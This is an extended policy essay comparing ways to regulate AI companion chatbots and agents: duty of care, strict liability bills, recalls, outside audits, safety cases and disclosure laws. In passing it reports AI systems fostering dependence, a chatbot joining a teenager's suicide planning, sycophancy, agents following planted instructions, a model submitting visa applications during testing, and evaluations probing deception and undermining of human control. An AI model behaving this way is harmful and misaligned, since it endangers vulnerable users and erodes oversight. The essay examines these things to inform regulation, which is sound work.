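Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, offer the most developed version of the argument. They call the two usual protections, age limits and filters on harmful output, "locks and blocks." They consider both necessary but argue that neither deals with a harmful relationship, which may develop over months of private conversation without any message that a filter should stop.

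The message "I'm glad you came back" is pleasant when software displays it once, but more worrying when a 15-year-old who has stopped seeing friends receives it every night. A filter that examines one message at a time can't distinguish the two cases because the wording is the same in both.

Several deaths drew attention to this problem. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide after a sustained romantic exchange with a character on Character.AI. Adam Raine died after long use of ChatGPT, a general assistant. Fraser and colleagues treat such cases as warnings that reveal a plausible mechanism, but accept that they don't establish general causation or show how common the harm is. They also cite OpenAI data implying more than a million suicide-related conversations a week, but that figure reflects how many distressed people use ChatGPT and would be large even if the product helped all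 of them.

Some evidence suggests that companies design for attachment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) cites leaked documents that describe Meta training chatbots to message users first to improve "re-engagement and user retention". The advocacy group argues that companies with this incentive should not be the only judges of their own designs. Fairplay has made the same complaint about general assistants. When OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, Fairplay (2025) objected that a teen label does not make a product safe, and that the company should not aim ChatGPT at minors until it had proved the product safe for them.

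However, Fraser and colleagues report that many people use AI companions alongside human relationships, and that most know they are talking to software. When OpenAI made ChatGPT less emotional, some users reported a sense of loss, as Replika's users had after a similar change. Because removing a feature can hurt users, any limit on personas should come in gradually and with notice.

The groups also have stronger evidence that chatbots respond badly to crises than that their personas cause harm. In October 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", partly because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. OpenAI could fix that fault without changing the product's persona. To show that the persona itself does harm, researchers would have to compare versions that differ only in persona.

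### What a duty of care would require of a developer

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require chatbot companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, and to show they have done so through safety evaluations with published results. Fraser and colleagues would extend a duty of care to users of any age, because illness, grief or isolation may make a person vulnerable.

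Suppose OpenAI wanted every dot to text its user each evening and ask how the day had gone. Under a duty of care, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The developer lists the people likely to receive the texts, including a teenager on a parent's account, and the harms it can foresee, such as lost sleep or growing dependence on the dot.
2. It tests the feature on a small scale. It might check whether the texts lengthen late-night conversations, or whether users begin to describe the dot as their main source of support.
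3. It takes reasonable precautions. It could stop the texts at ten o'clock, end them when the user doesn't reply, or switch them off for minors. If none of this works, it drops the feature.
4. It keeps the evidence and publishes the results.
5. It watches for harm after release and changes the feature if harm appears.
6. If someone is hurt anyway, a court decides whether the company did what a reasonable developer would have done, given what it knew or should have known.

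American judges sometimes use the Hand formula to decide whether a company took reasonable care. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L. If stopping the texts at ten costs OpenAI $100,000 a year in lost subscriptions (B), and late texts would otherwise cause one injury every two years with a loss of $500,000, then P × L is $250,000 a year and the company should stop them. The formula depends on a good estimate of P, and nobody has a reliable one for most persona features. Fraser and colleagues suggest that coroners record when conversations with a chatbot were connected to a suicide, which would be a modest improvement.

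A list of banned features might include a rule that no character may claim to have feelings. That rule is clear, and an inspector can check it by reading transcripts, but a developer could obey it and still send the evening texts, which might create the same attachment. Lists also go out of date, while a duty of care covers new features from the day they appear. The companion apps of 2025 had no cloud computers or payment cards, so a list written for them would probably miss features specific to agents.

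The disadvantage of a duty of care is that a company cannot be sure it has complied until a court says so. Fraser and colleagues expect companies to press for detailed rules, and warn that Britain gave in to similar pressure. Its plan for a broad duty on online platforms became a set of fairly specific requirements, and a platform that meets them is protected from liability. Fraser and colleagues would keep specific rules for known dangers and have regulators and companies write guidance together, but complying with all of these would not be a complete defence.

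Their version of the duty also includes acting in users' best interests, which would be demanding for a shopping agent. Meta plans to charge businesses when Muse completes a sale, and this duty could stop Muse from favouring a shop because the shop pays Meta.

Existing law gives regulators some power. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has published a guide to using laws on privacy and deceptive practices against chatbot makers. But a lawsuit usually starts after somebody has been hurt, and the company may not survive to pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects its technology to stay in use under licence. The group therefore puts prevention first and treats the courts as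 a fallback.

### The People-First Chatbot Bill is stricter than a duty of care

Fairplay, EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America have written a model law on chatbots. Its current version, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), would require providers to assess the risk of emotional dependence, compulsive use and "covered harms", meaning death, a suicide attempt or a psychiatric emergency that needs urgent treatment, and to publish information about that assessment at least quarterly. For users they know or should know are under 18, providers would have to disable any feature that creates an unreasonable risk of these outcomes. The state's attorney general would set the measurements and could prohibit particular features for minors.

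This part of the bill resembles a duty of care, but its liability section goes much further by imposing strict liability. A provider would be liable for any injury it caused a user through the chatbot, even if it had "exercised all reasonable care". EPIC defends the approach by comparing chatbots to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails to open.

The comparison with a charger doesn't quite fit the bill's text. Someone burned by a charger ordinarily has to show that it was defective, whereas the bill requires only that using the chatbot caused the injury. In a suicide with several contributing causes, a careful company and a careless one could owe the same damages. That would give both a strong reason to avoid risky designs, but it would also push them to refuse conversations with distressed people, some of whom have nobody else to talk to at the time.

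The bill's wording also suits chatbots that converse better than agents that act. The bill does not define "injury", so it is unclear whether money lost through an agent's mistaken purchase would count. The liability section protects only users, so a stranger whose address an agent had disclosed would have no claim under it. The bill's privacy rules, however, could restrict agents severely. If the user had not given the chatbot a piece of personal data, the provider could use it only with consent and to fulfil an express request. Muse would probably break that rule if it suggested a grocery list, unasked, because its user had saved a recipe video on Instagram. The groups regard memory and initiative, which make an agent useful, as sources of attachment.

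Democratic Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version in the House on 9 July 2026. According to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* (2026), legislators in seven states had introduced versions by then. In Illinois, the *Chatbot Provider Liability Act*, as introduced, defines a chatbot in nearly the same way. The federal bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

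### What the laws demand of the product

Legislators have mostly chosen specific obligations over a general duty. California's Senate Bill 243 and New York's 2025 statute both require a procedure for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and referring that person to a crisis service. Neither law prohibits a character from claiming to have feelings or pleading with a user to stay.

California went further on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 laws to protect children from technology (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*). The package limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*) and penalises companies for harm to children (Education Week, 2026, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*). A session limit addresses the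 relationship more directly than a filter does, because it restricts the length of a conversation regardless of its content. It is a poor fit for agents, though, because a dot may work for six hours on a task that its user discussed for two minutes.

| Rule | Stage | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force since November 2025 | Crisis protocol; regular notices that the user is talking to software |
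| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Published crisis protocol; annual reports to the state; reasonable measures against sexually explicit material for minors |
| Australia's online safety code | In force since March 2026 | Written risk assessment; age checks or output safeguards, depending on risk; complaints system; annual reports |
| California's 2026 package | Signed 10 September 2026 | Limits on chatbot sessions; penalties for harm to children |
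| New York's 2026 law | Enacted in October 2026, according to Mills | No "unsafe" chatbot interactions with children |
| People-First Chatbot Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Safety by design; limits on the use of personal data; liability for injuries |

Mills reports that New York's newer law and California's package both require companies to show that they considered vulnerable users before release. That is close to the first step of a duty of care. The effect of New York's law will depend on what counts as "unsafe". If the term covers only sexual or suicidal content, the law adds another content filter, but if it includes encouraging dependence, developers will have to reconsider how they design their characters.

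Australia regulates what an AI system can produce through a code drafted by industry. A government regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, approves and enforces the code, with penalties of up to A$49.9 million. A service at high risk of producing restricted material, such as instructions for self-harm, has to check ages and control access. One at medium risk can choose between age checks and safeguards on its output. The code also applies to sites that distribute models, including Hugging Face. Fraser and colleagues consider it the strongest of the early regulatory systems on accountability, but find few measures in it that deal with unhealthy relationships.

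OpenAI's critics praise some of its policies, including moving a severely distressed user to a less emotive model and responding to signs of emotional reliance on the chatbot. No outside body can enforce these policies, and outsiders can't easily check how well they work. Even so, OpenAI invented the sort of protection that these critics want to make compulsory, which suggests that regulators will need AI companies' help to write good rules.

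China's December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services prohibited providers from designing their services with the goal of replacing social contact or inducing dependence, and from obstructing users who want to leave. The draft also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. In February 2026, the British government said it would extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to all one-to-one chatbots, some of which the act did not cover. This change alone would not cover a character that makes a teenager feel guilty for logging off, because such a character produces no illegal content.

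### Does Muse count as a companion chatbot?

A law on companion chatbots covers only the products that meet its definition. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) groups the main definitions by what they depend on. California's depends on what a system can do, and New York's on how it behaves. The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill, uses the developer's intent, meaning whether the company designed or marketed the system to simulate a relationship. By February 2026, bills in seven other states had copied California's approach, and legislators in Washington and Tennessee were considering both states' approaches.

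The California and New York definitions probably give opposite answers for Muse.

| Part of the definition | Applied to Muse | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| California: adaptive, human-like responses | Muse converses in ordinary language, in a style the user selects | Yes |
| California: can meet a user's social needs | It can discuss a user's worries, although Meta sells it for errands | Probably |
| California: can sustain a relationship | It keeps its name and memories from one conversation to the next | Yes |
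| California's exemption: "used only for" purposes such as productivity | Some users will also chat with it | Probably not exempt |
| New York: retains information to personalise engagement | Muse has a memory | Yes |
| New York: asks unprompted questions about emotions | Its unprompted messages are mostly practical suggestions | Unclear |
| New York: sustains a dialogue on personal matters | It can, if the user raises them | Probably |
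| New York's exemption: "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency | Meta presents Muse as a way of getting things done | Probably exempt |

Whether each state's law covers Muse depends mostly on its exemptions. In California, one conversation about a broken engagement may be enough to show that people do not use Muse only for productivity, whereas the wording of New York's exemption depends heavily on how Meta advertises Muse. The result would probably be the same for Dots. Fraser and colleagues similarly think that California's law covers ChatGPT and that New York's may not. They want lawmakers to include general assistants because many of the worst reported cases involved one.

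New York's test about emotional questions is easy to avoid. A developer could add one line to the system prompt telling the agent never to ask questions like "Are you nervous about tomorrow?" The agent could still ask practical questions like "Shall I reorder the dog food?" and would fall outside the definition, even if its users had grown just as attached to it.

Jolly, Meta's mascot for Muse, hardly affects either result. California's definition mentions human-like features only as one way a system might meet social needs, and New York's doesn't mention appearance at all. Fairplay's complaint therefore falls largely outside both definitions. It fits better with bills in Utah and Nebraska, which Gluck and Fryc describe as covering human-like chatbots that have at least a million monthly users and that minors are likely to use. Muse has enough users nationally, and a cartoon on a billboard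 could be evidence that minors are likely to use it. The FTC's rule on children's online privacy already treats animated characters as one of many signs that a service is aimed at children.

The People-First bill avoids most of this argument by covering any automated system that simulates conversation. That clearly includes Muse and dots, but it might also include an old customer-service program that follows a script. A definition this broad is easier to defend when the obligation is a duty of care, because what counts as reasonable care depends on the product. An airline could probably meet the duty for its booking bot with little work, while Meta would have to find out how months of unprompted messages affect the people who receive them.

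## The case for independent testing, certification and recall

Under a duty of care, the developer judges its own product until somebody sues. For medicines, American law instead requires the maker to prove to a regulator that a drug is safe before selling it, keep reporting problems afterwards, and withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. The law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026) proposes similar treatment for AI companions in *From Bans to Recalls*. Her paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, appeared four months before Muse, but much of it applies to agents too.

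### Bernstein's public-health framework

Regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. An app sold as a treatment for depression needs approval, while a companion app that a depressed person talks to every night does not. Bernstein wants regulators to consider a product's effect on health instead. She points out that they have expanded what they regulate before. Until 2013, they supervised software only when it was part of a machine, such as an X-ray scanner.

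Under her framework, a company would have to show before launch that its product stays within guardrails, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. After launch, the company would monitor the product for as long as people used it and report harm to a regulator, which could order a recall. The monitoring has to continue because the product and the company's incentives change. A companion that passed its tests as a subscription service might become more demanding once it carried advertising.

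Bernstein wants a minimum standard that binds all companies. She doesn't expect them to make their AI companions less absorbing voluntarily, because a company that does so loses users to competitors that don't.

A company could probably test for guardrails and excessive use in a few months. Showing that a product does not displace human relationships is much harder, because the effect may take years to appear. A regulator that required such proof would approve almost nothing unless it accepted short trials that prove little. This seriously weakens the case for approval before launch. It matters less for recall, which Bernstein considers more urgent because so many companions are already on sale.

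She also argues that bills banning AI companions for minors are really recalls, since a company can redesign its product and return to the market. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a recall normally identifies a defect in a particular product, whereas these bills cover a whole category, including products nobody has tested.

Bernstein cites a travel-planning bot as an example of what the bans would not cover. Muse plans travel, but it also has a face and a memory. Virginia's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds no meaningful policy distinction between AI companions and other chatbots that people use for companionship. On that view, the framework covers Muse, though a regulator would have to add tests for mistakes with money and private data.

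### What each kind of check can show

Outside evaluators give a product tasks and record what it does. Their access limits what they can learn. With an ordinary account, they can see that an agent sent a message it shouldn't have, but they need the seller's logs to find out whether the model misread the request or followed a planted instruction.

The value of independent testing depends partly on what the tests cover. OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. These are important hazards of a model, but a buyer could not learn from the results whether an agent pays too much for shoes.

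Common Sense Media publishes ratings for parents. Its testers use a product as a young person would, often through accounts registered to teenagers, and judge it against the group's published principles for AI. They then assign it a risk level, from minimal to unacceptable. In April 2025 the group, working with Stanford University's Brainstorm laboratory, rated social AI companions an unacceptable risk for minors. Nina Vasan, the psychiatrist who directs the laboratory, warned in *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests’* of a "potential public mental health crisis".

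In August 2025 Common Sense Media gave Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, the same rating. In one test conversation on a teenager's account, the assistant had joined in planning a suicide and later brought it up again. Within days Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm with teenagers, although a Reuters investigation had also put the company under pressure.

A rating of this kind covers the product as customers receive it, including the persona and age settings. It can show that a dangerous answer is possible, but not how often one occurs, and it may be out of date after the next update.

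ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, applies to the company instead of the product. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. An auditor using it might ask Meta who approves a new personality for Muse and whether that person first assesses the effect on users, but the auditor doesn't have to test the personality itself. A company can therefore hold the certificate and sell a bad product. The certificate is still useful, because a company without such procedures is less likely to notice that the product is bad.

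Certifying a particular product is closer to what most buyers imagine. A laboratory tests a sample toaster against a published standard, and the maker may then put the laboratory's mark on identical toasters. It's hard to define "identical" for an agent. The certificate would have to specify the model, system prompt, personalities, tools and permission software, and a change to any of them could invalidate it. Somebody would also have to write the standard and decide, for example, how many unwanted purchases an agent can make and still pass.

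An audit can compare a specific claim with the evidence for it, as Trail of Bits did for WhatsApp's private AI feature. Audits are better suited to Meta's narrow claims about passwords than to a broad claim that a product is "safe".

Incident reports can reveal problems that no tester thought of. Bernstein would make them compulsory and have them cover both injuries and changes in how people use a product, such as the hours they spend with it. She also asks whether schools should report on AI tutors that act as companions, since the maker may not see what happens in a classroom.

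She answers the complaint that reporting is a burden by saying that companies already collect the data for advertising and training. This answer works better for data on hours of use than for data on harm. Meta's logs might show that Muse sent an address to a stranger, but not that the stranger turned up. The number of reports also means little unless the company says how many tasks its agents carried out.

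Existing American reporting rules are aimed at larger dangers. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, defined mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk. In October a White House task force told AI companies to report incidents too, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. Neither rule is likely to cover an agent that buys the wrong sofa.

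### What recall means for software and for a persona

Bernstein notes that companies start most recalls themselves, partly because they know a regulator could order one. No American regulator has that power over AI companions. She suggests giving it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the FTC, or a new body.

Software can usually be recalled by remote update, without the owner returning anything. Carmakers already do this through over-the-air recalls, which repair a fault without any action by the owner. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars this way to strengthen the checks on drivers using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Four months later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked.

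Meta repaired the Muse app for Macs with a similar update, but this wasn't a recall. A recall would have added an official notice of the fault, an estimate of how many users it affected, and a regulator with the power to check the repair. These matter more when a company updates its product every day, because it can fix or reintroduce a fault without anyone outside the company noticing.

The order would also have to specify what to withdraw, such as a setting, the latest model, one personality, or the whole product for users under 18. Going back to the previous version is often quickest. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. But going back may reintroduce old security flaws, and no recall can retrieve an email that an agent has already sent or reach every copy of OpenClaw on users' own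 machines.

Foreign companies might ignore an order. Bernstein would have Apple and Google remove these companies' apps from their American app stores. She also mentions pressure on payment companies, which the United States has used against online gambling. This would work fairly well for phone apps and less well for agents people use on the web.

A persona is harder to withdraw than a faulty setting because users may feel its loss, as Replika's users did. Bernstein treats their distress as a reason to act before more people become attached. This is sensible, but it doesn't help people who are already attached.

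Character.AI phased out open-ended chat for minors in autumn 2025, first limiting it to two hours a day and then lowering the limit until it ended such chats in late November. A recall order could require similar steps and let users keep their saved conversations. But if a personality is encouraging people to harm themselves, the company should switch it off the same day and direct its users to human help.

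Withdrawing a product may hurt some people even when it is justified. *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, argues that bans would deprive young people of support available at any hour. Bernstein herself cites a study in which 3% of participants said Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. Such reports can't show what would have happened without Replika, but a regulator should consider them before removing a product.

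### A safety case for an agent with three personalities

Imagine an agent called Pip, which reads email, books travel and makes purchases of up to $200. Users choose one of three personalities, called Brisk, Warm and Joker. A safety case for Pip starts with a top claim that is precise enough to be wrong:

*Version 5 of Pip is acceptably safe for adults who use it for email, travel and shopping, whichever personality they choose.*

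"Acceptably safe" here means fewer than one serious unwanted action per 100,000 tasks, and no more emotional dependence among its users than among users of a version with no personality. Five sub-claims support the top claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Permissions:** the personality cannot change what Pip is allowed to do | Inspection of the code shows that the permission check runs outside the model and never receives the personality's text | Pip can still do something unwise that it has permission to do |
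| **Mistakes:** Pip meets the limit on serious unwanted actions in each personality | 300,000 simulated tasks per personality, some with planted instructions, produce no serious unwanted action | Real inboxes are messier than simulated ones |
| **Approval:** users notice a bad request, whichever personality presents it | A trial in which each personality asks people to approve purchases, some with deliberate errors | People may pay more attention in a trial than at home |
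| **Dependence:** no personality makes users more dependent than the plain version does | A three-month trial that assigns users at random to a personality or the plain version | Attachment may take longer than three months to develop |
| **Correction:** the company will notice a failure and reverse it | Monitoring records; a rehearsal in which staff withdraw one personality within an hour | Some harm never appears in the logs |

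The sub-claim about dependence is the weakest, especially for Warm. The company can run as many simulated tasks as it needs, but it can't make users form a friendship with Warm any faster. People who volunteer for a trial may also be less lonely than those who would later talk to Warm every night.

The top claim is true only if all five sub-claims are true. A reviewer who is 70% confident about dependence and 95% confident about each of the others should be at most 70% confident in the top claim, and only about 57% confident if the doubts are independent. More tests of the permission software would hardly change this. The company would do better to release Brisk and Joker first and continue the trial of Warm.

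It could also look for evidence from other stages of development. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, describes a useful approach in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo plans to examine whether OpenAI's models undermine human control by asking whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Pip's developer could ask the same questions about dependence, beginning with whether training rewarded longer conversations.

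A safety case also shows which findings the company needs to check again after an update. If the company rewrites Warm's instructions, it has to reassess Warm's mistakes, approval requests and effect on dependence, but it doesn't have to inspect the permission software again. If it replaces the model, it has to reassess all three personalities in the same way.

### What outside assessors examine

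The most thorough outside checks arranged so far examine models. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work with the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of the scope as "models during training and internal use". METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models.

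Bad results would matter to anyone who owns a dot, because a model that deceives its developers could also deceive customers. But even if the results were good, they would be weak evidence that a dot signs in safely or asks for approval clearly.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment, starting in early December, in which Transluce's staff will review OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, it accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

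Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The critics are right that the assessors have less access than Altman promised, though they still have more than outsiders usually get.

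The White House has obtained a broader but vaguer commitment. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary September 2026 agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. In December the six signatories, which include Meta and OpenAI, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month "to monitor model safety". They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

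The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. That could cover an agent that accesses an account its user never connected, but not one that makes a foolish purchase through an account it is allowed to use. The published commitments don't require an auditor to examine Muse or dots as customers receive them.

Efforts on children's chatbots deal more directly with consumer products but are at an earlier stage. In May 2026 BBB National Programs, an American organisation that runs industry self-regulation schemes, presented a proposed AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative. *AI Companion Tech Governance* (Engle, Atleson and Evans, 2026) describes two phases. In the first, developers, child psychologists and consumer groups would agree on safeguards for chatbots that children use, including ways to measure how common harm is. In the second, BBB National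 Programs would publish the safeguards, ask companies to adopt them and set up a third party to hold the companies to account.

The plan covers deployed chatbots, including those in games and consumer goods, so an assessor could examine a talking toy as well as the model behind it. But companies would join voluntarily, and *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen’s Friend*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the stakes are too high to rely on self-regulation.

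### Cost, speed and who pays the auditor

Suppose clinicians read 1,000 test conversations for each of Pip's three personalities, at ten minutes a conversation and $100 an hour. One round would cost $50,000, and monthly rounds would cost $600,000 a year. Meta could easily afford this, but a small company might give up. Rules could reduce this problem by requiring less of agents that have few users and can't spend money, but they can't remove it, because a small company's agent can hurt a person as badly as Meta's can.

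Updates raise a different difficulty, because drug approval takes years and OpenAI changed the models behind dots within two months of launch. The FDA partly addresses this for medical software that uses AI by letting a manufacturer submit a plan that describes its future changes and how it will test them. If the agency approves the plan, those changes need no new application. A developer could likewise agree in advance that new voices need only a short test, while a new model or payment tool needs a full one.

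Requiring approval before launch may also conflict with constitutional protections for free speech. Engle and colleagues consider it unclear whether chatbot laws would survive in court, and note that rulings on social media laws "do not bode well". Bernstein replies that her rules concern how a product works, not what it expresses. She cites a March 2026 jury verdict that found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design. That verdict supports holding companies responsible after harm, but it doesn't settle whether a state may require companies to get permission before releasing a chatbot. Recalling a product with a proven defect is probably easier to defend.

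The hardest objection to answer is that companies choose their own auditors. Refusing payment, as Transluce does, only partly helps, because an evaluator still needs the company's permission to test again. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its published principles for outside assessors, asks for time to fix problems before publication. This is reasonable for a security flaw, but less so for a personality that is harming people in the meantime.

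METR has been unusually open about how its relationships with AI companies affect its work. After reviewing OpenAI's safety tests for an earlier model, METR (2025) removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, though it said its conclusions did not change. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the organization's need for good relations with companies affected the project's design.

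An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that audits are more reliable when companies don't choose or pay their own auditors. Industrial plants there had hired the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, which Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, auditors were instead assigned to plants at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limits, and the plants then polluted less. A regulator could assign auditors to consumer agents in the same way, and have them open ordinary customer accounts so that the company could not prepare a special version for the test.

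## The case for narrower rules on disclosure and parental tools

Audits, approval before launch and a broad duty of care all cost money. Users are also worse off when a company responds by dropping a feature, refusing to discuss a subject or asking everyone for identification. Some policy analysts conclude that broad limits on chatbots would do more harm than good. They want legislators to act on documented harms, make companies disclose a few important facts, give parents better tools, and otherwise leave adults to choose.

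### Acting on documented harms

The fullest version of this argument comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which technology companies help to fund. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, accepts that children's suicides show a need for regulation. Ambrose would set standards for chatbots that act as therapists, encourage parental controls such as time limits, and require chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis service. Parents could also mark a device as a child's, so that apps would recognise a child without checking everyone's age. Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors, government-set time limits and rules against sycophancy.

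*AI Companions*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, similarly recommends that regulators identify the main risks and target those. By this standard, a legislator could act on Muse's disclosure of a user's home address, but not yet on its mascot's appeal to children.

The standard's weakness is that companies hold most of the evidence, and they have little reason to look for harm if regulation depends on documenting it first. Ambrose wants Congress to fund more research, but researchers would also need access to conversation logs.

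Ambrose's case against rules on sycophancy is only partly convincing. The term is vague, and a regulator might struggle to distinguish flattery from good manners. But Ambrose also cites a study in *Science* that found people prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad. That finding is a reason to doubt that competition between companies will fix the problem.

The most useful proposal for agents is Ambrose's call for chatbots to label paid recommendations, as search engines do. Once Meta starts charging businesses for sales made through Muse, a user who asks for running shoes won't be able to tell whether the fee affected the suggestion. A law would have to cover commissions as well as advertisements, or Muse's recommendations might not need a label.

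### Privacy, free expression and benefits to users

A service that has to exclude children must also check every adult's age. If it asks for an identity document, it may store the person's legal name with their most private conversations.

Parental tools raise their own privacy problem. The America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* calls for accounts that let parents monitor and control a child's use of AI. Ambrose objects to making companies collect children's conversations for parents, because some teenagers ask a chatbot about sexuality or abuse when they can't ask at home. People who agree on "empowering parents" may therefore want quite different products.

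Companies argue on free-expression grounds that a chatbot's output is speech, and users may have a right to receive it whoever or whatever produced it. Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output was speech when Sewell Setzer's mother sued. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat a language model's output as speech, which left the question open. Disclosure rules are easier to defend, because since 1985 the Supreme Court has given states some room to make businesses state plain facts about what they sell.

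Ambrose also fears that a duty of care would make companies block helpful conversations about suicide or eating disorders along with harmful ones. This could affect many people. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, cites a survey in which 13.1% of young Americans, or about 5.4 million people, had used generative AI for mental-health advice.

However, the fact that people use chatbots does not show that they benefit. In one study that JCOTS cites, chatbots trained for mental-health treatment reduced depression and anxiety after two months, but the advantage was negligible by the third. In another study, which simulated teenagers' mental-health emergencies, general chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22% for companion chatbots. This difference supports Ambrose's view that a law should not treat the two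 kinds alike, although JCOTS rejects that distinction.

### What the law makes a chatbot disclose

The European Union has the broadest disclosure rules. Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to design chatbots and agents so that people know they are dealing with AI, and to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Anyone who publishes a deepfake or uses an emotion-recognition system professionally must tell the people exposed to it.

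The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists one grace period, which covered marking the output of systems already on the market and ended on 2 December. All of the article's transparency duties now apply, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU has postponed most of the act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*.

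The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as telling people that they are dealing with an AI. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt them formally only once every language version was ready. One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough, but a sentence in the terms of service is not, and neither is calling the product an "assistant". Companies will probably also need periodic reminders for children, AI companions and agents whose actions the user has to control. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks.

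The law waives disclosure when it is obvious that a user is dealing with an AI, but the guidelines keep this exception very narrow. OpenAI's dots are now available in Europe, and having a cartoon face in a beret probably doesn't exempt them.

An agent should also tell people other than its owner that it is an AI and whom it represents. If a dot writes to a landlord in Lyon, it should tell the landlord that it is an AI and whom it is writing for. This may be the most valuable duty in the guidelines, because the landlord, unlike the dot's owner, doesn't already know that the dot is an AI.

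American states concentrate on companion chatbots and specify the timing of disclosure more exactly. The table combines the lists in MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* and the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), as they stood before the autumn's new laws.

| State | Repeated reminders for adults | Repeated reminders for minors |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Colorado, Iowa, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
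| Connecticut, Georgia, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | None | Every three hours |
| Hawaii | None | Every hour |

California and Oregon require a notice to adults only if a reasonable person might otherwise think the chatbot was human, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* explains. Washington requires one at the start of every interaction.

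Three hours is a strange interval between reminders for a relationship that develops in short sessions. Someone who talks to a companion for 40 minutes every night spends 243 hours a year with it and never sees a reminder.

### Whether reminders work

Disclosure can have a large effect when it gives people new information. In a 2019 study by Xueming Luo and colleagues, more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received sales calls from a chatbot or a human. The customers had no other reason to suspect a machine, and purchases fell by about 80% when the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call.

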